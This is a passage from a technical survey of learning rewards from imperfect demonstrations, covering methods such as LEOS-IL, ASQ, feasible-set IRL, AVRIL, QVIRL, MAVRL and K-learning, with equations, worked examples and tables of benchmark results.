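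The estimated probability of optimality then provides a reward for soft actor-critic. During training, LEOS-IL treats the robot's own actions as suboptimal examples and repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring demonstration pairs as optimal.

Pan and colleagues built six demonstrators by mixing data from a fully trained policy with data from an early stage of its training. The share of optimal data ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The final returns over five runs, with standard deviations, were as follows.

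| Task and shares | LEOS-IL | ILEED | GAIL, all data | GAIL, optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1–0.9 | 6,085 ± 147 | 1,428 ± 80 | 1,387 ± 301 | 5,660 ± 164 |
| Ant, 0.05–0.15 | 5,932 ± 335 | 1,377 ± 62 | 1,440 ± 202 | 5,542 ± 168 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–0.9 | 8,751 ± 1,798 | 1,526 ± 1,020 | 3,036 ± 1,186 | 9,278 ± 496 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.05–0.15 | 7,335 ± 1,316 | 3,768 ± 177 | 3,163 ± 1,417 | 9,194 ± 848 |
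| Walker2d, 0.1–0.9 | 3,959 ± 671 | 440 ± 313 | 949 ± 297 | 3,703 ± 1,012 |
| Walker2d, 0.05–0.15 | 2,962 ± 340 | 605 ± 95 | 738 ± 163 | 3,533 ± 782 |

LEOS-IL comes close to GAIL trained only on the optimal data, and sometimes beats it. However, the data fit its assumptions exactly, and Pan and colleagues did not compare it with VILD. Its advantage over ILEED also depends partly on when training stops. On a fourth task, Swimmer, ILEED's best saved policy had a return of 345, higher than LEOS-IL's final 305, but ILEED's return had fallen to 17 by the end of training. On Ant, even ILEED's best policy had a return of only 2,189.

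LEOS-IL's initial estimates were almost exact when the shares were widely spread, but too high when the shares were all low. On Walker2d, true shares of 0.05 to 0.15 were estimated at 0.18 to 0.29, and only 43 per cent of the pairs that the classifier labelled optimal were optimal. Relabelling during policy training raised this figure to 92 per cent.

But relabelling requires choosing what fraction of the data to label optimal, and Pan and colleagues set this fraction to the true average. On Ant with low shares, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while halving it made little difference. Guessing low is therefore safer when the right value is unknown.

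LEOS-IL can represent a repeated mistake as long as some demonstrators make it more often than others. If they all make it equally often, the classifier cannot separate it from good behaviour. If each demonstrator has different bad habits, a single suboptimal policy cannot describe them all.

### Neglect that looks like indifference

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study mistakes of attention. A person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

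The model shows why. Each trajectory has features φᵢ, such as distance from the laptop, and

p(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ bᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and bᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product bᵢθᵢ affects the data. Neglect (bᵢ = 0) and indifference (θᵢ = 0) therefore fit equally well, however many demonstrations of the same kind the person gives.

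With their method, ASQ, the robot asks the person instead. ASQ first looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, using simulations to estimate how much a feature varies when someone does or does not optimise it. A language model can remove features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. When learning the reward, ASQ assigns different values of bᵢ to the old and new demonstrations.

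In simulation, Merker and colleagues gave the robot ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five new ones. ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features, although its advantage varied when two features were neglected. Neglect was not always harmful. For example, demonstrators who ignored the cup's height above the table often kept the cup low anyway by attending to the other three features.

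In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people each gave demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. Both differences from the first condition were statistically significant but small.

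The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study tested the value of asking, not the ability to detect neglect. The main comparison also used separate values of bᵢ only in the explanation condition, so it measures the combined effect of the explanations and the separate values. The detector also relies on variation. The joystick operator who always steers 1 unit too far left keeps a consistent distance from the centre line, so ASQ would probably not ask about that distance.

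### Bounds on lost reward instead of a noise distribution

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about how errors are distributed, but it requires an upper limit ε(k) on how much return demonstrator k loses compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's loss under that reward is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but not enlarge it.

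Suppose again that action 1 earns d and action 2 earns 0. A demonstrator who picks action 1 in 80 per cent of cases loses 0.2d if d is positive and 0.8|d| if it is negative. If this loss is limited to 0.1, d must lie between −0.125 and 0.5. A second demonstrator, who picks action 1 in 95 per cent of cases and whose loss is limited to 0.01, narrows the range to between about −0.011 and 0.2.

The range still includes zero, a reward under which every action is equally good. Kim and colleagues choose the reward in this range that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. If the baseline picks actions by coin toss, this rule gives d = 0.2.

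They tested the approach on demonstrators whose mistakes were entirely systematic. In a grid world with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the other 19. The researchers measured how much less return the truly best policy earns under the learned reward than the policy which that reward favours. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with feasible sets, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. Likelihood methods tend to reward whatever demonstrators do often, and nearly all the demonstrators ignored any given shortcut.

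A test with a language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and wrote a dummy call for the other four. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than chance.

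Kim and colleagues also prove that, on some data, maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error while feasible sets recover the reward almost perfectly. The maximum-entropy methods in the proof and the grid-world test used fixed noise levels, so these results do not directly cover VILD, which estimates those levels. Still, estimating the noise would probably not have helped in the grid world, because all the demonstrators were equally consistent.

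The weakness of feasible sets is that someone must supply the limits. A limit that is too low rules out the true reward, and one that is too high rules out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but acknowledge that a more principled way to choose them is still needed.

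## The reward as a latent variable: AVRIL and Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning

The feasible-set method keeps many candidate rewards but trains its policy on one of them. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives every candidate a probability instead. It treats the reward function R as a latent variable with a prior p(R) and updates the prior on the demonstrations D:

p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R)

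Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this because a typical set of demonstrations fits several quite different rewards. They drew samples from the posterior, which works in small problems. Variational methods fit a distribution q(R) by maximising an ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

The likelihood below normalises the probability of each choice over the actions in one state, so it has no partition function over trajectories and there is no max–min problem here. The hard part is now working out which choices a reward would produce.

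### Boltzmann rationality and the scale of the reward

The usual link is Boltzmann rationality:

p(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Here Q*(s, a) is the ordinary optimal Q-value under R, with no entropy bonus, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) applies the same coefficient to whole trajectories, which gives the maximum-entropy model. The formula above, which is the competing model from the taxi study, differs because its demonstrator may err now but evaluates each action as if all later actions would be optimal.

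We can read β as a noise level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* models the same kind of choice as picking the option with the highest value of β × utility + ε, where ε is random. In the Boltzmann formula, ε has a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of 1.28, so the demonstrator misjudges each Q-value by about 1.28/β. VILD's covariance C(k) describes slips that are equally likely however much they lower the Q-value, whereas under Boltzmann rationality serious mistakes are rare. At β = 2, the demonstrator prefers an action whose Q-value is 0.1 lower in 45 per cent of cases, and one whose Q-value is 3 lower in 0.25 per cent.

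Because Q* scales with the reward, a change in β can offset a change in the reward's scale and leave the likelihood the same, as a change in temperature could in the maximum-entropy model. In the earlier example, an expert prefers action 1 (worth d) to action 2 (worth 0). Suppose the expert now chooses action 1 in 80 of 100 choices, and d has a standard normal prior.

| Assumed β | d with the highest likelihood | Most probable d, with the prior |
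|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The values in the middle column all fit equally well. If β is unknown and its prior is flat in log β, the posterior for the size of d is exactly its prior, and we learn from the data only that d is positive. The scale therefore has to come from the prior, either directly or through a fixed β that sets the units of reward.

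*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) makes the same point about goals, where assuming a larger reward amounts to assuming a more competent demonstrator. It therefore rescales the Q-values in each state to run from 0 to 1, which makes the best action e^β times as likely as the worst in every state. But the demonstrator is then assumed to be equally careful everywhere, whether a mistake lowers the return by 0.01 or by 10.

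The reward remains ambiguous even when β is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the demonstrator's complete policy then determines the reward only up to shaping and up to moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. Part of this ambiguity arises because adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. A prior that favours small rewards will select some of the rewards that fit the policy equally well, for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator.

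### AVRIL: a second network in place of the solver

To estimate the first term of the ELBO, we would draw a reward from q, compute Q* for that reward, and evaluate the likelihood. In a one-step choice Q* is the reward, but in a longer task we would have to solve a control problem for each sampled reward, and each update of q needs new samples. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training one deep Q-network can take hours and that inference would repeat this thousands of times. The gradient would also have to pass back through every step of the solver.

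Their method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), trains two networks at once. An encoder outputs a mean and variance for the reward at each state, or each state and action, which together define q(R). A second network outputs Q-values, Q_θ(s, a), and no solver is involved. For every recorded transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the objective adds up three terms:

log [exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_θ(s, b))] − KL(q(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a))) + λ log q(Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s′, a′))

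The third term links the encoder to the Q-network. By the Bellman equation, the difference Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s′, a′) is the reward that the Q-network implies. If the two Q-values are 5 and 4 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 1.4, and the third term is large when the encoder assigns 1.4 a high density.

AVRIL's objective is no longer an ELBO once Q_θ replaces Q* in the likelihood. The ELBO averages the log-likelihood over rewards drawn from q, each with its own Q*, whereas AVRIL's first term contains no reward and uses only one set of Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar call a single joint optimisation "theoretically suspect" because one Q-function cannot reflect a whole distribution of rewards, so they add a constraint that ties Q_θ to q.

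What suffers is the variance. Suppose the prior is standard normal and the implied reward at some state and action is 0. The best mean is then 0, and the variance v maximises

−½(v − 1 − log v) − (λ/2) log v

which gives v = 1 − λ. A small λ returns the prior, and at λ = 1 or above the variance shrinks to zero. The number of demonstrations does not appear, because each further visit adds to both terms in the same proportion, whereas a true posterior narrows as data accumulate and contains no λ. Disagreement between the implied rewards from different visits can keep some variance alive, but that measures something else. The critical value of λ is also lower if the tie covers more terms than the KL divergence does.

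*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports this sensitivity in a 3 × 3 grid where sampling gave the correct answer. At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.1, the result was essentially the prior.

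AVRIL imitates better than this suggests. Without the last two terms, its objective is behavioural cloning. With a standard normal prior and a satisfied constraint, the KL term adds a penalty of half the squared implied reward, which discourages Q-values that are inconsistent from one step to the next. Chan and van der Schaar tested the method on CartPole (balancing a pole), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Lunar Lander, using 1 to 15 demonstrations, ten repetitions and no practice in the environment. It reached the demonstrator's level on all three, though not always as quickly as methods built only for imitation.

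The medical test used intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. Each day's decision was whether to ventilate the patient and, in a harder version, whether to give antibiotics as well. AVRIL predicted the clinicians' held-out decisions with the highest accuracy and average precision in both versions, though the margins were small. On the ventilation task, the area under the curve, which is the chance of ranking a ventilated patient above an unventilated one, was between 0.904 and 0.920 for all seven methods.

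The learned reward also looked plausible. The reward for ventilating rose as blood oxygen fell below average, and in a linear version blood pressure had the largest weight. A new policy trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as AVRIL's own. These results don't test the posterior, because nobody knows the clinicians' true reward, and agreement with their decisions can be high even when the posterior variances are meaningless.

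### A Gaussian over Q-values

Computing Q* from a reward is expensive, but the reverse takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) used this to build a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes Q-values and computes the reward they imply. It then evaluates the prior probability of that reward and the likelihood of the demonstrations given the Q-values. The samples come from the true posterior, but the method becomes too slow as problems grow.

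Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL, 2026) fits a Gaussian to the optimal Q-values instead of sampling them. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short vector from which a kernel computes correlations. The model needs these correlations because demonstrations reveal only differences between Q-values. If two Q-values each have a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of their difference is 4.24 when they are independent and 0.42 when their correlation is 0.99. Without correlations, the model couldn't represent certainty about which action is better together with uncertainty about how good either is.

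The reward's distribution then follows from the equation above, except that the maximum of several Gaussians is not a Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method that Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c, let ω² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c and ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω. The mean of the maximum is exactly

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν)

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and its cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, compares that with the third action, and so on.

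If the next state has two actions whose Q-values are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A simpler option is to take the action with the highest mean and ignore the others. Here that would set the next state's value to 0 instead of 0.56, which would overestimate the current reward by 0.51 at γ = 0.9. Bajgar and colleagues found that this shortcut works well in most cases and recommend it as a starting point.

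### A loss that can exceed the evidence

QVIRL's objective has the shape of an ELBO: a log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the implied reward distribution to the prior. Its likelihood term, however, is

Σ log E_q[p(a | s, Q*)]

which takes the log of an average, whereas the ELBO takes the average of the logs. Suppose q is split evenly between Q-values that give the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 and Q-values that give it 0.1. The log of the average is log 0.5 = −0.69, and the average of the logs is −1.20. By Jensen's inequality the first is never smaller, so the objective is at least as large as the ELBO and may exceed the log evidence. Bajgar and colleagues accordingly call it "ELBO-like".

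It does exceed the evidence in the simplest case. Let β = 1, let d again have a standard normal prior, and suppose the expert picks action 1 once. By symmetry the evidence is one half, with logarithm −0.69. A Gaussian q with mean 0.37 and variance 1 has an objective of −0.61, using the method's own formula for the averaged probability:

p(action 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + 3w²/π²)))

where m and w are the mean and standard deviation of d.

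More data does not fix this. Suppose the expert makes unlimited choices, 80 per cent of them for action 1. The true posterior converges to d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But QVIRL's likelihood depends only on the averaged probability, and many Gaussians average to 80 per cent, including one with mean 1.39 and no spread and another with mean 1.51 and standard deviation 0.79. The KL term selects the second, so in this example the method stays uncertain however much data it receives. The ELBO would penalise the spread once for every choice, and this penalty would eventually outweigh the KL term.

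Bajgar and colleagues tried sampling Q-values and differentiating through the samples, which would let them use the ordinary ELBO. This method trained more slowly and imitated less well, though they did not tune it extensively. In continuous environments they also multiply the KL term by a weight λ, because small batches of data upset the natural balance between the terms. This λ has a different purpose from AVRIL's, but users still have to choose its value.

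### Calibration, games and choosing what to ask

The main test of the posterior used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps and β = 2. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples from the true posterior for comparison. A well-calibrated method's 90 per cent intervals contain the truth about 90 per cent of the time.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the sampled reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
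| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward (random 0, optimal 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL did badly even though the researchers gave it knowledge of the dynamics and tuned its λ on ten other grids. QVIRL's calibration is impressive, but its prior was the distribution that had generated the rewards, and its β was correct. It also helped QVIRL that, with at most 25 recorded steps for 64 states, few states had the repeated visits that would expose the excess uncertainty described above.

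The tails of QVIRL's posterior are less accurate than the middle. A cautious policy can maximise its average return over the worst 10 per cent of rewards in the posterior. With ValueWalk's samples, planning this way raised that average from 59.9 to 62.1. With QVIRL, the average rose from 49.0 to 49.7, which is within the error, and the return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

QVIRL is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw images. On two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations per game, it scored close to IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single soft Q-function rather than a posterior. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

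| | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

QVIRL also predicted held-out expert actions much better, with log-likelihoods of −2.09 on Pong and −5.19 on Space Invaders, against −8.79 and −8.99 for the best of the other methods. Part of this lead may come from the scoring, because only QVIRL's predictions were averaged over a posterior, which makes mistakes less confident.

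Uncertainty about the reward is most useful when the learner can choose which demonstrations to request. In active learning on the grids, the algorithm chose up to 30 starting states, each time selecting the one from which a five-step demonstration was expected to reveal the most about the reward. QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries, as expected if its variances barely respond to data. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had reported that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for this purpose, and used sampling instead. In Lunar Lander, where sampling is impractical, QVIRL's choices clearly beat random ones.

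The method still needs β in advance. Bajgar and colleagues trained it with four values of β, each on demonstrators with each of the same four values. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was safer than overestimating it, and with a single demonstration a deliberate underestimate worked best. They suggest that future work infer β along with the Q-values, which would need a strong prior on the size of rewards.

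### MAVRL: one reward from four kinds of feedback

Other kinds of feedback constrain the reward in different places. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, extend AVRIL to preferences between trajectories, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. All four depend on one shared reward, so their log-likelihoods simply add up, and each has its own parameters for how reliable the person is:

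- *Preferences.* The probability of preferring the first trajectory is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in return.
- *Demonstrations.* These follow Boltzmann rationality, with a separate β.
- *Ratings.* The person perceives the return with some random error and reports the band, say 1 to 5, into which it falls. The boundaries between bands need not be evenly spaced.
- *Stops.* At each step, the probability of stopping the robot is 1 − exp(−κL), where L is the value lost so far through poor actions, with older losses discounted, and κ is the supervisor's strictness.

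The reliability parameters control how much a piece of feedback can change the reward. When the model assigns two trajectories equal reward, the log-likelihood of one comparison has a slope of β/2 with respect to Δ. This slope is 2.5 for a careful labeller with β = 5 and 0.005 for a labeller who is almost guessing, with β = 0.01. Baur and colleagues therefore say that the feedback types don't have to be weighted by hand.

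That is only partly true. Preferences and ratings use rewards sampled from the encoder, as in a proper ELBO. Demonstrations and stops use the separate Q-network, as in AVRIL, and can influence the reward only through the consistency term. The researchers tune the weight on that term, which therefore affects how much demonstrations and stops influence the reward relative to preferences and ratings. Because the Q-network is separate, the full objective is not a lower bound on the evidence, although Baur and colleagues describe it as one.

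They trained policies on the learned rewards in six simulated tasks. They then measured each policy's return under the true reward, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets about 100.

| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
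| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The last column uses more data than the others. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of items, combining all four types scored 46.3 on the trap grid, against 74.5 for preferences alone. On the cliff grid, all four types scored 61.9, against 99.1 for demonstrations with ratings. Combining types can help a great deal, but some of the gain in the table comes from the extra data, and dividing a small dataset among four types can lower the score.

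The researchers also tested MAVRL with wrong assumptions about how reliable the feedback is. When they generated preferences with β = 0.01 but set β = 5 in the model, the return on the cliff grid with all four feedback types was still 90.3, because the other feedback outweighed the noise. When they instead generated demonstrations with β = 0.1 but set β = 10 in the model, the return fell to 38.1. Corrupting all four types at once gave 43.2, no worse than corrupting the demonstrations alone. MAVRL could in principle infer these parameters under suitable priors, but in this test they stayed fixed at the wrong values. All the feedback was simulated, so these results don't show how well the four formulas describe people.

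### Where the entropy appears

The KL term in the ELBO equals −H(q) − E_q[log p(R)], so subtracting it adds the entropy of q(R). In AVRIL, QVIRL and MAVRL, this entropy measures uncertainty about the reward. None of these methods gives a policy a bonus for being random. The likelihood accounts for the demonstrator's randomness through β.

| Method | Entropy over | Does it fall as demonstrations accumulate? |
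|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | The policy's actions | Not if the expert keeps varying |
| VILD | The policy's actions, and each intended action | Not in general |
| Exact Bayesian inference | Rewards | Yes |
| AVRIL and MAVRL | Rewards, one state and action at a time | Barely, where λ sets the variance |
| QVIRL | Rewards jointly, through the Q-values | Yes, but possibly not far enough |

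A maximum-entropy policy that matches the expert who picks action 1 in 80 per cent of cases has an entropy of 0.50 nats, whether the expert has made ten choices or ten thousand. The posterior for d, however, narrows as the number of choices grows. With β = 1 and a standard normal prior, its standard deviation is about 0.57 after ten choices and 0.24 after a hundred, and its entropy falls from about 0.86 to −0.02 nats.

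*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) includes both entropies in its objective, adding the policy's entropy to a KL divergence between a reward distribution and its prior, and returns to a max–min problem. Its reward can also vary between occasions for the same state and action, as dopamine signals do in animals, whereas Bayesian methods usually assume one fixed reward that the learner doesn't know.

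Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a fixed reward, the policy with the highest expected return averaged over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. The spread of the posterior matters to a risk-averse learner. In a small grid, Bajgar and colleagues left the reward of one tile unknown and showed QVIRL a single demonstration. Under the mean reward, the route across that tile was worth 8.0 and the route around it 5.2. When they subtracted two standard deviations from each reward, the value of the route across fell to 2.7, and the agent went around.

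## An action whose reward is unknown: what the bound leaves out about exploration

Unlike Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, control as inference usually produces agents that don't track their uncertainty about the reward, even when they start out not knowing the rewards of their actions. They plan with one estimated reward per action, and the entropy term spreads their choices according to those estimates. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that this produces random action rather than investigation. A softmax policy tries an action more often when its estimated reward is higher, whether that estimate comes from a thousand trials or none.

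### One unknown action

In the example, an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The other N − 2 actions are distractors that give 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001 in the experiments. The agent knows everything except which reward action 2 gives, and it would find out by trying action 2 once.

The usual measure of exploration is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best action from the start. Bayesian regret averages this loss over the prior, which here covers the two possible rewards of action 2.

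The Bayes-optimal agent tries action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, it loses nothing. If the reward is −2, it loses 3 once and takes action 1 from then on, so its average regret is 1.5. Trying action 2 first gives a higher expected total reward than always taking action 1 whenever the agent has more than three choices to make. This kind of planning is intractable in larger problems, because the agent has to consider everything it might observe later and how it would respond.

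Thompson sampling, a heuristic from 1933, is much simpler. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its posterior and acts as if it were real. Here it tries action 2 with probability one half, whatever N is. If action 2 is good, the agent misses it once on average, for an average loss of 1. If action 2 is bad, the agent eventually loses 3. The average regret across the two cases is 2.

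A softmax agent uses the expected reward of action 2, which is 0, and tries it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(1/α) + (N − 2) exp((1 − ε)/α))

At α = 1 and N = 10, the agent chooses the action with the unknown reward 3.9 per cent of the time. With a thousand actions, this falls to 0.037 per cent, or about once in 2,700 choices, because the agent's random choices are spread over distractors it has nothing to learn about.

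Changing the temperature does not solve the problem. With ten actions and α = 0.1, the agent tries action 2 about once in 196,000 choices. As α tends to infinity, the probability of trying it rises only to 1/N, and a high temperature also makes the agent use less of what it learns. At α = 1 and N = 10, an agent that has discovered that action 2 gives a reward of 2 still takes it only 23 per cent of the time.

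### K-learning: a bonus for what is unknown

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, had already proposed an algorithm, K-learning, that turns uncertainty into value. For an uncertain payoff X, define

C(X) = α log E[exp(X/α)]

The certainty equivalent of a random payoff X is the guaranteed payoff that an agent with utility function exp(x/α) would find as attractive as X. By Jensen's inequality, it is never below the average of X. If X is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, it equals m + v/(2α), so uncertainty adds a bonus of v/(2α). The exponential is the only curved utility function for which the certainty equivalents of independent payoffs add up, a property the Bellman equation relies on.

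Suppose the variance of the agent's belief about a mean reward is at most σ²/(n + 1) after n tries. K-learning then computes

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + σ²/(2α(n + 1)) + Σ_s′ E[p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(K(s, a)/α)

and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(K(s, a)/α). Apart from the second term, these are the soft Bellman equations with estimated rewards and dynamics. If the dynamics are uncertain too, σ² has to be larger.

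Exact inference also used the logarithm of an average exponential, but applied it to chance in the environment, which led the hospital robot to choose the unreliable corridor. K-learning applies it to the agent's own ignorance and takes a plain average over chance. Luck in the corridor has no bearing on the next delivery, whereas if action 2 turns out to earn 2, it will do so every time. If the agent is too optimistic about something it can find out, it loses little reward.

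The temperature now follows from the uncertainty. For any α, the expected value of the best action satisfies

E[maxₐ Q(s, a)] ≤ α log Σₐ exp(C(Q(s, a))/α)

A small α makes the bonuses large, and a large α gives the policy's entropy too much weight, so the bound is tightest at a value in between. With a thousand actions, the true expectation is 1.5 (2 if action 2 is good, 1 otherwise). The bound is 7.91 at α = 1 and reaches its minimum of 1.94 at an α of about 0.097. At that temperature, K-learning assigns action 2 a value of 1.93, although its average reward is 0. After the agent tries action 2 once, nothing is uncertain, so the best α is zero and the agent takes the better action from then on.

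The table gives the chance of trying action 2 on any one choice, and the average regret up to and including the first try.

| Number of actions | Softmax, α = 1: chance | Softmax: regret | K-learning: chance | K-learning: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 13.7 | 88% | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.37% | 136 | 92% | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.037% | 1,361 | 94% | 1.53 |

O'Donoghue and colleagues report a regret of at most 2.2 for K-learning in their simulations. They say the softmax agent's regret grows linearly with N at best and typically exponentially. By the formula above, it grows linearly with N at a fixed temperature and exponentially with 1/α.

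O'Donoghue also gives a schedule for α that avoids solving an optimisation problem in every episode. For a repeated choice among ten actions with σ = 1, α starts at 1.04 and falls to 0.25 by the hundredth choice and 0.03 by the ten-thousandth. With either method, the Bayesian regret after T steps grows no faster than L^1.5 √(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the episode length and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is within a factor of L of the best that any algorithm can achieve in the worst case.

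### Tests of K-learning

In O'Donoghue's tests with ten actions and noisy rewards, Thompson sampling did best when its assumptions were correct. When he gave the algorithms priors that were wrong about which actions were promising, it did very badly, while K-learning did about as well as UCB, which uses no prior. K-learning also did better than Thompson sampling when the rewards were noisier than the algorithms assumed.

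DeepSea is a harder test. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner. On a 30 × 30 grid, an agent that moves at random would reach it about once in a billion episodes. The table shows regret as a multiple of the lowest regret on that grid size, averaged over five runs.

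| Algorithm | 10 × 10 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|
| K-learning, optimised α | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| K-learning, scheduled α | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Best estimate, with 5% random actions | 31.82 | 6.12 |

O'Donoghue and colleagues later added soft Q-learning to the comparison. Its learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well. The same pattern appeared with neural networks, but that comparison is less controlled because K-learning and Thompson sampling used ensembles of networks and soft Q-learning did not. Differences between the members of an ensemble encourage exploration on their own.

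### VAPOR: the probability that the optimal policy passes through

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines optimality in an uncertain environment as the posterior probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there.

A chain of states shows why the visit matters. At each state the agent can leave for a reward of zero or move right for a tiny negative reward, and the last state earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Moving right is optimal in every state if the last reward is 1 and in none if it is −1, so in each state it has a one-half probability of being optimal. An agent that moves right with this probability, choosing independently in each state, completes ten moves once in 1,024 episodes on average, no better than soft Q-learning. The optimal policy reaches the second state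 only if the last reward is 1, so whenever it reaches that state, moving right there is optimal. An agent that takes this into account needs two episodes on average to reach the end. Thompson sampling also needs two, because it keeps to one sampled environment for the whole episode. Its average visit probabilities equal the posterior that Tarbouriech and colleagues define.

That posterior is usually intractable, so their method, VAPOR, approximates it. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that a policy visits state s and takes action a at a given step. If σ(s, a) measures the uncertainty about the reward, VAPOR maximises

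Σ λ(s, a) [E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

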